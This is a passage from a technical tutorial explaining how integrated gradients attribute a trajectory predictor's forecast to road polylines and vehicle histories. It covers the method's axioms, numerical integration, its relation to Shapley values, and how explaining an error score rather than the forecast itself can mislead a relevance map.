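# Integrated gradients for trajectory predictors: what relevance maps show about a model's use of road geometry

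## What does a trajectory predictor read, and what is a relevance map?

A trajectory predictor is a model, now usually a neural network, that forecasts where a road user will go over the next few seconds. Its inputs are that road user's recent motion, the motion of others nearby and a map of the road. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) describes how a self-driving car's planning software takes these forecasts as input and discards any possible course for the car that would lead to a collision.

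The network outputs a forecast but no explanation of it. Integrated gradients is an attribution method that assigns each input a number, called its relevance, for its share in the output. Researchers colour the lines of the road by these numbers and call the drawing a relevance map. How far a dark road border can be taken as a sign that the model has understood the road depends a good deal on the network's inputs and outputs.

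### From a recording to vectors

In *INTERACTION Dataset*, Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2019) used a drone to film a German roundabout where entering traffic must yield, recording 1,083 vehicles in 55 minutes. They reduced the video to ten frames a second, stabilised it and ran an object detector to put a box around each vehicle. They then linked the boxes into tracks and smoothed the tracks. They also supplied a map, accurate to centimetres, that includes road borders, lane markings, signs and rules such as right of way.

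The predictor therefore receives only positions and map lines, not video. *Generalizability Analysis of Graph-based Trajectory Predictor with Vectorized Representation* (Lu, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) gives its model one second of the past and trains it to forecast the next three. The car whose future the model forecasts is called the target agent, and its observed past is called its history.

Many earlier systems drew the map and tracks as a top-down image and processed it with an image network. *VectorNet* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2020) keeps the geometry as coordinates instead. It picks points at equal distances along each lane marking or border and joins neighbouring points with straight segments, called vectors, to form a chain called a polyline. Past paths are converted in the same way, except that their points are a tenth of a second apart. A car moving at 8 metres per second therefore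 produces vectors 0.8 metres long. This means the length of a history vector indicates speed, while the length of a road vector depends only on the chosen spacing between points.

Each vector is straight, so a curve appears only as a change in direction from one vector to the next. For example, if the border of a roundabout with a 15-metre radius is split into 2-metre vectors, each vector turns about 7.6 degrees from the one before it.

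Coordinates also need an origin. Gao and colleagues put it at the target agent's last observed position and turn the axes to match its heading. Two cars that enter two different roundabouts in the same way then produce similar numbers, and the network need not learn the manoeuvre afresh for every place on Earth. The price is repeated work, since the software must recompute the whole scene for each further target. Centring is usual but not universal: *Words in Motion* (2024) covers *Words in Motion* (2024)

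 examines three predictors, and one of them, HPTR, encodes the position of each element relative to the others.

### How VectorNet turns vectors into a path

VectorNet describes each vector by the coordinates of its start and end, attributes such as "road border" or a timestamp, and the number of the polyline it belongs to. A piece of the roundabout's outer border might be written as (12.0, −3.1), (13.9, −2.5), border, 41. Lu and colleagues add features such as velocity, heading and vehicle size, which are zero for map vectors.

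The network first processes each polyline separately. The same small sub-network turns each vector's list into 64 new numbers. For each of the 64 positions, max-pooling then keeps the largest value among the polyline's vectors. If three vectors have the values (0.2, 0.9), (0.7, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.3) in two of these positions, the pooled result is (0.7, 0.9), and the third vector contributes nothing to it. VectorNet attaches the pooled numbers to each vector's own, repeats the procedure over three layers, and pools once more to get a single description of the whole polyline. A vector that never supplies a maximum has no influence on the forecast until some change makes one of its values the largest. This alone can make one segment of a smooth border dark on a relevance map and its neighbour pale.

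Next, the network uses attention to combine information across polylines. It computes a query, a key and a value from each polyline's description, each of them a list of numbers. It takes the dot product of the target's query with every key, converts the results into positive weights that add up to one, and uses these weights to sum the values. In matrix form this is softmax(QKᵀ)V. The target's description now includes information about the border, the lane markings and the cars already in the ring. A small final network, the decoder, turns this description into a path, written as a series of coordinate offsets from the last observed position.

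Gao and colleagues also measured how much the map improves predictions. On Argoverse, a public collection of driving scenes, a model that received only the target's own history had an average error of 5.24 metres after three seconds. Adding the map cut the error to 3.94 metres, and adding the other agents cut it to 3.84. So the map contains useful information that a network can learn to use. But these are average errors from separately trained models, so they don't show what any one model relied on in any one scene.

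### Several futures instead of one

The car at the roundabout may take the first exit, stay in the ring or stop to yield, and its past motion may fit all three. The original VectorNet predicts a single path. Training that penalises distance from the true path can pull that prediction towards the middle of two plausible routes, which here could put it across a traffic island.

Current trajectory predictors output several possible paths, each with a probability. Most of these predictors are transformers, networks built mainly from attention layers. *Wayformer* (Nayakanti, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2022) feeds agent histories, road segments and traffic lights into one attention encoder. On the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, it takes up to 512 road features and 64 surrounding agents. To save computation, the first layer can compress these inputs into a smaller set of learned slots, which need not correspond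 to particular road lines. The decoder turns each of a set of learned queries into a probability and a path, with a mean position and a spread at every time step. The benchmark version produces 64 such paths per decoder, then merges them and reduces them to six.

In *Motion Transformer with Global Intention Localization and Local Movement Refinement*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues stay closer to VectorNet at the input. Their model, MTR, keeps the polylines and the max-pooling, but each polyline attends only to its 16 nearest neighbours. For the output, they grouped the endpoints of true paths in the training data into 64 typical destinations and gave each its own query. MTR predicts a path for each destination and revises it over six layers, each time using the 128 map polylines closest to the current path. The parts of the road it uses therefore depend on the forecast so far.

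Both designs remain in use. *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* (2025) builds on MTR, replacing its fixed destinations with ones that depend on the scene. *PanguMotion* (Ren, Li and Song, 2026) inserts blocks from a language model into a predictor and processes driving as a continuous sequence.

A relevance map divides a single number, the explained score, among the model's inputs. If a model predicts six weighted paths, that score could be, for example, the probability of one path, its endpoint or its error, so the analyst has to choose which to explain.

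### Measuring the error

Suppose a predictor predicted three possible futures for a car, and the car then took the first exit. The table shows each prediction's distance from the car's true position, in metres.

| Forecast | Probability | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the ring | 0.6 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Take the first exit | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
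| Stop and yield | 0.1 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 12.0 | 7.0 |

The minimum average displacement error, or minADE, is the smallest of the averages, here 1.0 metre. The minimum final displacement error, or minFDE, is the smallest distance at the last time step, here 1.5 metres. Neither measure uses the probabilities, so the predictor in the example is not penalised for assigning twice as much probability to the car staying in the ring. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which introduced the Waymo dataset, makes this criticism of minADE and proposes a further measure that takes confidence into account.

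The miss rate is the share of cases in which no forecast ends close enough to the true endpoint. Miss rates from different datasets are hard to compare because the definition of "close enough" varies. In *Argoverse 2* (2023), a forecast must end within 2.0 metres of the true endpoint. Lu and colleagues allow 1 metre sideways and, lengthwise, a limit that rises with speed from 1 to 2 metres. An endpoint 1.5 metres too far along the road is therefore a hit in *Argoverse 2*, but a miss under Lu and colleagues' rule at 5 metres per second, where the lengthwise limit is 1.375 metres.

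None of these three measures accounts for the road. An endpoint 1.5 metres to the right of the true one adds the same distance whether it lies in the lane or beyond the kerb.

### What a relevance map shows

An attribution method takes a trained model, a scene and one output score to explain, and gives every input a number that is positive if the input raised the score and negative if it lowered it. Integrated gradients does this by tracking how the score responds as the inputs move from a reference, called the baseline, to their actual values. The numbers add up to the difference between the score in the real scene and the score at the baseline. Say the predicted probability that a car takes the first exit of a roundabout is 0.05 at the baseline and 0.30 in the real scene. The 0.25 difference might divide into 0.15 for the car's own history, 0.10 for the outer border, 0.05 for another car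 in the ring and −0.05 for everything else.

To draw the map, Lu and colleagues add up the relevance of each vector's features, drop the sign, and shade the vector darker for larger values. The map shows the roundabout from above, with some stretches of border and some past paths standing out from a pale background. Because the sign is dropped, an input that lowered the score looks the same as one that raised it by the same amount.

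### Relevance, accuracy and representation

If the outer border comes out dark on the relevance map, we can say that it changed the score, as long as we specify which score and relative to which baseline. A border that affects the probability of an exit may have little effect on the speed at which the car takes it.

A relevance map does not show whether the forecast was right, which can only be checked against the recorded future. A predictor can be accurate on a straight, empty road by extending the car's past motion, with little relevance on any road line. Conversely, in one example from Gao and colleagues, the correct lane received a reasonable attention weight although the predicted path was inaccurate. Attention weight is a different quantity from relevance. Relevance and accuracy are easy to confuse when the explained score is itself a measure of error, as it is for Lu and colleagues.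 Relevance then shows which inputs made the forecast better or worse than the baseline forecast, but a forecast can improve on the baseline and still be badly wrong.

It is harder to tell from a relevance map whether the model represents the shape of the road. A network might encode the border's curve and keep its predicted path inside it, or it might have learned only that slow cars with a border close on their right tend to turn right. Either network could produce the same dark line on the map, because relevance is assigned to individual vectors, while the curve depends on how those vectors are arranged. Distinguishing the two requires changing the border's shape or examining the network's internal features.

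In *Can I Trust My Trajectory Prediction Model?*, Motzkus, Schlauch and colleagues examined the internals of a small version of Wayformer. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the encoder's output as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature responded most strongly to scenes with left turns, and when they raised it artificially, forecasts in randomly chosen scenes shifted to the left. This is good evidence that the model has an internal direction for "turn left" and that its forecasts depend on it. It is weaker evidence that the model uses road geometry, because the feature could draw on the bend of the lane, the car's own rotation over the past second, or both.

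## How do integrated gradients divide a score among inputs?

The simplest measure of an input's share in a score is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when that input changes slightly. In a linear model this is all one needs, because each coefficient times its input is exactly what that input adds. In a deep network it can miss an input altogether. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced integrated gradients, show this with a network that has a single input:

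f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a function commonly used in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. So f equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and only x can have raised it. But the curve is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is 0, and a score based on that gradient alone gives x no credit.

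A trajectory predictor can have the same problem. When it assigns a probability close to 1 to a car taking the first exit, a small shift in the road border barely changes that probability, even if the border is what made it so high.

Gradients in deep networks are also noisy. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) fed an image classifier successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score itself, so an explanation based on the gradient would change noticeably from frame to frame while the prediction stayed nearly the same.

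### The formula

Integrated gradients avoid relying on one point by collecting the gradient along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input. The relevance of input i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here F is the explained score, x is the list of actual inputs and x′ is the baseline. The number α runs from 0 to 1 and gives the position on the line from x′ to x, so at α = 0.5 every input is halfway between its baseline value and its actual value. The derivative ∂F/∂x_i is the slope of the score with respect to input i at that point, and the integral averages this slope over the line. The relevance of input i is the average slope multiplied by the factor in front, which is the change in the input from its baseline value to its actual value.

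In the ReLU example, x goes from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so it averages 1/2, and the relevance is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals the whole rise in the output. The kink at x = 1 makes no difference because a single point adds nothing to an integral.

When there are several inputs, they all change together along a straight line from the baseline to their actual values. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the example F = x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0). The slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, which rises from 0 to 1 along the line and averages 1/2. The slope with respect to x₂ is x₁, which also averages 1/2, so each input gets 1/2.

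Because of the distance factor, an input whose value equals its baseline value gets a relevance of exactly 0, however much the model depends on it.

### The axioms

One common test of an attribution method alters the pixels with the highest relevance and checks whether the score drops, but the score may drop merely because the network has never seen such a damaged image. Sundararajan and colleagues found no test that could separate a fault in the attribution method from a fault in the model or from the effect of altering the data. They therefore justified their method with axioms, properties that any reasonable attribution method should have, rather than with experiments alone. In the table, A_i(F) is the relevance of input i for the score F, with the input x and the baseline x′ fixed.

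| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If input and baseline differ in one place only, and the scores differ, that place gets non-zero relevance. | x_j = x′_j for all j ≠ i, and F(x) ≠ F(x′), imply A_i(F) ≠ 0 |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with equal outputs for every input get equal relevances. | F(z) = G(z) for all z implies A_i(F) = A_i(G) |
| Completeness | Relevances add up to the change in the score. | Σ A_i(F) = F(x) − F(x′) |
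| Linearity | Relevances for a weighted sum of scores are the weighted sum of the relevances. | A_i(aF + bG) = a A_i(F) + b A_i(G) |
| Dummy property | An input that never affects the score gets 0. | ∂F/∂x_i = 0 everywhere implies A_i(F) = 0 |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable inputs with equal values and equal baselines get equal relevance. | F unchanged by swapping i and j, x_i = x_j and x′_i = x′_j imply A_i(F) = A_j(F) |

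Integrated gradients satisfy all six properties. The dummy property holds because the average of a slope that is always 0 is 0, and linearity holds because differentiation and integration are both linear. Because of linearity, an analyst who wants to know why a trajectory predictor prefers the first exit to staying in the ring can explain the difference between the two scores by subtracting the relevances for staying from those for exiting.

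Implementation invariance holds because the gradient depends only on how outputs vary with inputs. Two older methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, violate it because they pass the score backwards through the layers by rules that depend on how the layers are arranged. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two small networks, ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)). The networks have the same output for every input, but both older methods divide that output differently for each network. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

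This axiom also limits what a relevance map can show, because two predictors that give the same output for every possible scene have identical maps, even if only one of them encodes the curve of the road border.

### Why the relevances add up

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, by which the integral of a function's slope equals the function's total change. Write g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) for the score at the point α along the line. As α grows, input i moves at the constant rate x_i − x′_i. By the chain rule, the slope of g is the sum of each input's slope times its rate:

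g′(α) = Σ (x_i − x′_i) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the right side term by term gives Σ IG_i. The two are therefore equal, a property called completeness. Sensitivity follows. If only one input differs from the baseline, the distance factor makes every other relevance 0, so that input's relevance equals the whole change in the score.

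The proof needs some care with real networks, because ReLU and max-pooling are not differentiable everywhere. The 2017 paper requires only that the score be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, show that this is too weak with the counterexample of Cantor's staircase, a continuous curve that climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is 0 almost everywhere. They prove completeness under two stronger conditions: the score may change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the input, and it must be differentiable at almost every point of the line itself.

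The second condition can fail. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has no partial derivatives anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the two inputs are equal at every point. Max-pooling in a predictor such as VectorNet produces the same kind of tie if a polyline contains two copies of the same vector and both start from the same baseline. Software still returns a derivative, chosen by a built-in rule, so the split of the score between the two copies depends on that rule.

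### Computing the integral

Nobody can solve the integral by hand for an ordinary deep network. Sundararajan and colleagues replace it with a sum over m equally spaced points:

IG_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) × Σ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂x_i, for k = 1, …, m

For the ReLU example with m = 5, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The slopes there are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the relevance is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 points it is 0.96. With a single point, the sum uses only the gradient at the input and gives 0, which is the failure we started from.

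Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5 per cent. They advise checking that the relevances add up to roughly F(x) − F(x′) and taking more steps if they do not. Their translation model needed 100 to 1,000 steps because it was highly nonlinear.

In later work, the number of steps needed varies widely. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) tested an image model and found that the gap was below 1 per cent of the change in output with eight steps, the fewest it tried. For a language model, *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 points for 123 of its baselines and 2,048 for the other five. The old range is therefore a starting point, and the gap needs to be checked for each new predictor.

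The sum needs closely spaced points where the slope changes quickly. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate upper limit on the error. This limit is half the sum, over all steps, of the slope's rate of change times the square of the step length. With equal steps, doubling their number roughly halves the limit. The paper's algorithm spaces the points unevenly to minimize it.

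Another option is to change the network. In *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) build a network entirely from polynomial operations, so that a small, fixed number of well-chosen points gives the exact integral. This rules out ReLU and ordinary normalisation, so the approach does not carry over to existing predictors. The researchers also warn that using too few integration steps can change the ranking of inputs as well as the total.

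Relevances can add up to the right total and still be ranked wrongly, because errors in different inputs can cancel. Take F = x₁² − x₂² at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0). The exact relevances are 1 and −1. Ten steps give 1.1 and −1.1, and a single step gives 2 and −2. Each pair adds up to 0, the correct total, so checking the total does not reveal the error even when each relevance is double its true size. A safer test is to increase the number of steps until the individual relevances stop changing. *Revealing Pathway Interactions* reports a similar comparison for the contributions of paths through its network. For the vast majority of images, the highest-ranked paths found with 64 steps overlapped by more than 90 per cent with those found with 512 steps.

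### Shapley values

Integrated gradients have a well-known rival from game theory. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game. Put the players in a random order, let them join one at a time, and record how much the payoff changes when each one joins. A player's Shapley value is the average of this change over all orders. For n players it is

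φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out player i. Here |S| is the size of the group, v(S) is its payoff, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order.

Shapley values explain a model by treating its inputs as players in a game, which requires a rule for what the score is when some inputs are absent. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes several rules in use, which give different results. The one closest to integrated gradients sets absent inputs to their baseline values.

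Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients with the Shapley value on F = min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), where the score rises from 0 to 1. Along the straight line from the baseline, the inputs are α and 3α, so x₁ is always the smaller. The slope is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and integrated gradients give relevances of 1 and 0. The Shapley value changes the inputs one at a time and averages over the two possible orders. If x₁ changes first, the minimum stays at 0 until x₂ changes, so x₂ receives the whole increase. In the other order x₁ receives it, so each input's average is 1/2.

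Integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide the same score differently, and both divisions are reasonable. Suppose a predictor's forecast speed is the lower of two limits, one set by the bend and one by the car ahead, and the bend's limit is lower. Integrated gradients credit only the bend, because its limit determines the forecast speed. Shapley values credit both equally, because the forecast speed would be 0 if either limit stayed at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results somewhat subjective, but it changes the relevance map. The car ahead would be blank under integrated gradients and as dark as the bend under Shapley values.

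Integrated gradients are closely related to Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi picture the baseline and the actual values as opposite corners of a cube with one dimension per input. Shapley values average over routes along the edges, where each input switches from its baseline to its actual value in one jump. Integrated gradients follow the diagonal. Splitting every input into many small portions and adding them in random order concentrates the routes near the diagonal, so for a smooth score the Shapley calculation approaches integrated gradients.

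One practical reason to take the diagonal is that it requires less computation. Exact Shapley values require the score for every group of inputs, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 inputs. Sampling random orders takes less computation, but a single order over Wayformer's 512 road features still needs 512 runs of the model. The edge routes also produce mixed scenes, in which some road lines have their real values and others their baseline values. These scenes may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

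### Is it the only method that satisfies the axioms?

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the axioms lead almost inevitably to integrated gradients, but researchers later found counterexamples to both claims in their argument. The first claim was that only path methods, which integrate the gradient along some path from the baseline to the input, straight or not, satisfy implementation invariance, the dummy property, linearity and completeness. The second was that the straight line is the only path that respects symmetry.

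Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, traced the first error to a theorem borrowed from economics about sharing the cost of a project. The theorem assumes that more demand never lowers the cost and that nobody pays a negative share. It covers only monotone paths, on which no input reverses direction. The theorem does not apply to neural networks because their scores can fall as an input increases and relevances can be negative.

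Their counterexample uses F = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). The path goes from (0, 0) up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0). The score stays at 0 on the first leg, rises by 1 on the second as x₁ grows, and falls by 1 on the third as x₂ shrinks. The relevance is therefore 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, even though x₂ ends where it began. Attribution along this path satisfies all four axioms, but no monotone path, or average of such paths, could give a negative relevance here.

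To exclude such cases, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no relevance be negative if the score never falls as inputs move from their baseline values towards their actual ones. For smooth scores, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and the dummy property are exactly the averages over monotone paths, a class that includes Shapley values.

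The second claim fails because symmetry applies only when two inputs share the same value and the same baseline. Lerma and Lucas construct paths that are straight in that case and curved otherwise, so the resulting method satisfies symmetry but differs from integrated gradients. They call their example artificial and don't consider it a reason to abandon the straight line.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, restate the result so that it holds. Among methods that use a single monotone path, only integrated gradients satisfy both symmetry and affine scale invariance. Affine scale invariance means that changing an input's units (from metres to feet, for instance) or zero point leaves its relevance unchanged, provided that the model and the baseline change to match. This requirement forces the path to keep the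 same shape for every input and baseline, which rules out Lerma and Lucas's curves.

Their other results single out integrated gradients without assuming a path in advance. One uses five conditions: linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality. Proportionality requires that if the score depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, each input's relevance is proportional to its value. Another result builds on how the score is divided when it is a simple product of inputs. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a zero baseline, Shapley values give each input half the score, while integrated gradients give x₁ 100/101 of it because x₁ appears as a factor 100 times.

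How much this matters depends on whether one accepts the extra axioms. Proportionality is natural when investors share a return, but there is less reason to require it when dividing a score among road coordinates. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best attribution method.

### What the axioms leave open

The axioms do not specify which baseline to use. In the product example, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the relevances from 1/2 each to 0 and 1, although the model and the input are the same. Sarpong and Commey treat both divisions as correct answers to different questions. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* by proving that, once the path is fixed, a set of axioms and a technical condition determine the division completely. The choice that matters is therefore the path and its starting point.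 This choice is especially awkward for road lines, because a coordinate of zero is itself a place on the road.

The axioms also leave open which score to explain, because they take the function F as given. Suppose a predictor computes raw scores for two manoeuvres, taking the exit and staying in the ring, and converts them into probabilities with a softmax. At the baseline both raw scores are 0, so each manoeuvre has a probability of 0.5. The real scene differs from the baseline only in the border, which lowers the raw score for staying to −2 and leaves the one for the exit at 0. The probability of the exit rises to 0.88. The border then has a relevance of 0.38 if we explain the exit's probability and 0 if we explain its raw score.

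A deeper difficulty is that the relevances do not show whether inputs interact. For example, x₁x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 both rise from 0 to 1 between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), and both inputs get 1/2 in either case. Yet the product rises only if both inputs do, while each input raises the average on its own. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they have addressed neither the interactions between inputs nor the network's logic.

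This gap matters for bends in the road, since no single vector contains a bend. Sarpong and Commey describe an extension called integrated Hessians, which assigns relevance to pairs of inputs by integrating second derivatives. The score must be twice differentiable, which rules out ordinary ReLU networks unless their kinks are smoothed first. Even if each of 512 road features counted as a single input, there would be 130,816 pairs to examine, and the steady curve of a roundabout involves many more than two vectors.

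## How are integrated gradients applied to polylines and histories?

To apply the formula to a trajectory predictor, an analyst must choose a single number to represent the forecast and a way to combine thousands of relevances into one colour per line. Both choices can change which lines appear dark.

### From a scene tensor to one number per vector

Predictors receive a scene as tensors, which are arrays of numbers with several dimensions. *Transfer Learning Study of Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Predictions* (2024) describes MTR's input as two arrays, one for the agents and one for the map, each of size N × P × C. N is the number of polylines, P is the number of points in each, and C is the number of features per point, such as location, heading or road type. VectorNet's data fit the same layout, with vectors in place of points.

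Given a trained model, a scene x, a baseline x′ of the same shape and an explained score F, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the model on the real scene and fix everything that F refers to, for instance which of the six predicted paths it concerns.
2. For k = 1, …, m, build the intermediate scene x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), run the model on it, and use backpropagation to get the slope of F with respect to every entry of the scene.
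3. Average the m slopes of each entry and multiply the result by x − x′ for that entry. This gives one signed relevance per feature.
4. Add up all relevances and compare the sum with F(x) − F(x′). If the gap is large, increase m.
5. Add up the C relevances of each vector, which leaves one signed number per vector.
6. For a drawing, drop the sign and shade each vector by the size of its number.

The map of the German roundabout that Lu and colleagues used has 113 polylines. If each had 20 vectors with 12 features, step 3 would produce 27,120 relevances for the map, and step 5 would reduce them to 2,260. The procedure has to run again for each additional target agent.

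Step 1 is easy to overlook. If F is the endpoint of the most probable path and the analyst picks that path again at every k, F jumps whenever a different path becomes the most probable. The gradients do not capture this jump, so the relevances no longer add up to the right total. Jumps can also occur inside the network. In MTR, the 16 neighbours that each polyline attends to can change as the coordinates move from the baseline to their actual values. One remedy is to take the neighbour lists from the real scene and keep them for all m runs, although the analyst is then explaining a slightly different model.

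The share of relevance assigned to the map, such as 10 per cent, also depends partly on the coordinate system. VectorNet and MTR both receive scenes already centred on the target agent. If a border lies 3 metres to the right of the car, the tensor stores that distance as a coordinate of the border. Any effect of the distance on the forecast is then attributed to the border, although the distance depends just as much on where the car was. An analyst who carried the gradients back through the centring step to the raw positions would assign part of the effect to the car's history.

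### Which number is explained?

Integrated gradients were developed mainly on classifiers, where the probability of the correct class is an obvious score. Lu and colleagues replace it with the negative mean squared error over the T time steps of the forecast:

F = −(1/T) Σ ‖p_t − y_t‖²

Here p_t is the predicted position at step t and y_t is the recorded position. Because of the minus sign, a higher score means a better forecast, and an input with positive relevance improved the forecast compared with the baseline.

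Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, distinguish three things an attribution method can explain: a model's prediction, its uncertainty and its performance. They chose performance because they wanted to know which information lets a predictor do well. That is a sensible aim for a developer comparing models on recorded data. But explaining performance requires the true future trajectory, so it can't be done while the car is driving, and it explains the forecast's accuracy rather than the forecast itself.

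Several other scores need no recorded future. One is a coordinate of the endpoint, such as how far to the left one particular path ends after three seconds. Its relevances are in metres, and a positive one means that the input moved the endpoint to the left. Merging the relevances for a position's two coordinates can lose this direction. *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), which uses plain gradients, computes them separately for the two coordinates of the predicted points and then takes the Euclidean length of the results, so values of 3 and −4 become 5.

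The probability of one path is the natural score to explain when asking why a model favours the first exit over staying in the ring, but it leaves out the path's shape, which a road border might be expected to influence. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) studies planning models that grade many candidate paths for the car, with separate grades for avoiding collisions, obeying traffic lights and staying on the drivable area. An analyst can use one candidate's drivable-area grade as the score to explain, so that the relevances concern the road directly. However, they explain the model's grade, which may be wrong, and they would differ for another candidate.

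A probabilistic predictor assigns a density to every possible future, so an analyst can compute the log-likelihood of either the recorded future or the model's own forecast for the real scene. The first is another measure of accuracy. The second, with the forecast held fixed, measures how strongly the model still favours that forecast as the inputs change. *What Do They See?* (2026) draws the same distinction for experiments that remove objects from camera images. The usual displacement errors compare a forecast with the true future, while the study's own measures compare it with the forecast for the unaltered image.

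### Prediction minus truth

The squared error has a particular effect on relevance, which the chain rule makes visible. The slope of the score with respect to input i is

∂F/∂x_i = −(2/T) Σ (p_t − y_t) · ∂p_t/∂x_i

The last factor is the sensitivity of the predicted position to the input. The score multiplies this sensitivity by p_t − y_t, the prediction minus the truth. The slope is positive if increasing the input moves the prediction towards the truth and negative if it moves the prediction away.

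Suppose a predictor has one output, 0.8h + 0.2m, where h is the history and m is the map. If h = 1, m = −1 and the true position is 1, the forecast is 0.6 and the score, the negative squared error, is −(0.6 − 1)² = −0.16. At a baseline of 0 for both inputs, the forecast is 0 and the score is −1. Integrated gradients divides this rise of 0.84 between the history and the map.

At the point α along the line, the forecast is 0.6α and the prediction minus the truth is 0.6α − 1, which averages −0.7. The relevances are therefore

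history: 1 × (−2) × (−0.7) × 0.8 = 1.12

map: −1 × (−2) × (−0.7) × 0.2 = −0.28

The attributions add up to 0.84, as completeness requires. The map made the forecast worse. Without it, the forecast would have been 0.8, with a squared error of 0.04 instead of 0.16. In absolute values, the attributions total 1.40, and the map accounts for 20 per cent of that. The colour would therefore mislead a reader who took it as a sign that the model makes good use of the road.

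In this linear model, each input's relevance is its contribution to the forecast, 0.8 or −0.2, times a common factor. The factor is twice the distance from 0.3, the midpoint of the baseline and actual forecasts, to the true value. We can now keep the model, scene and forecast fixed and change only what the car did afterwards.

| Explained score | History | Map | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted position | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
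| Negative squared error, truth 1 | 1.12 | −0.28 | 0.84 |
| Negative squared error, truth 0.6 | 0.48 | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| Negative squared error, truth 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative squared error, truth 0 | −0.48 | 0.12 | −0.36 |

When the true value is 0.3, the relevance map is blank because the forecast and the baseline forecast miss it by the same amount in opposite directions. When the true value is 0, every sign in the map is reversed. The model used its inputs in the same way in all five rows.

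The row for 0.6 describes a perfect forecast. Prediction minus truth is 0 at the real scene, so the plain gradient there would be 0 for both inputs. Integrated gradients avoid this by including the rest of the line. The map's relevance is −0.12, even though the forecast without the map would be 0.8, which is worse. The relevance is negative because the forecast is below 0.6 until the very end of the line, and the map lowers it further. A negative relevance means that the input lowered the score on average along the path from the baseline, but removing that input could still make the forecast worse.

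This row also gives relevances for the negative squared distance to the model's own forecast, a score that doesn't require a recorded future. In a model with a single linear output, this score gives the same relevance proportions as the predicted position.

With real paths the common factor disappears, because the difference between prediction and truth can vary with each time step and each of the two directions. Larger errors get more weight. For the car that took the first exit, the forecast for that exit was off by 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres after one, two and three seconds, and the error at three seconds makes up 64 per cent of the total squared error.

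The direction of the error matters more for road geometry. *TuringPAI* (2026), from the carmaker XPeng, describes a driving model that plans the car's own path from camera images. After six seconds, the uncompressed version's path is off by an average of 2.72 metres lengthwise and 0.41 metres sideways. In a forecast with these errors, the lengthwise part makes up about 98 per cent of the squared error. Near the real scene, the slopes of an error-based score would then mostly reflect how the inputs affect speed. A road border that keeps the path from drifting sideways could receive little relevance even if the model depends on it. Closer to the baseline, where the forecasts may leave the road, sideways errors can count for more. An analyst interested in the road can instead explain the sideways error or the endpoint's sideways coordinate.

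### Signed and absolute relevance

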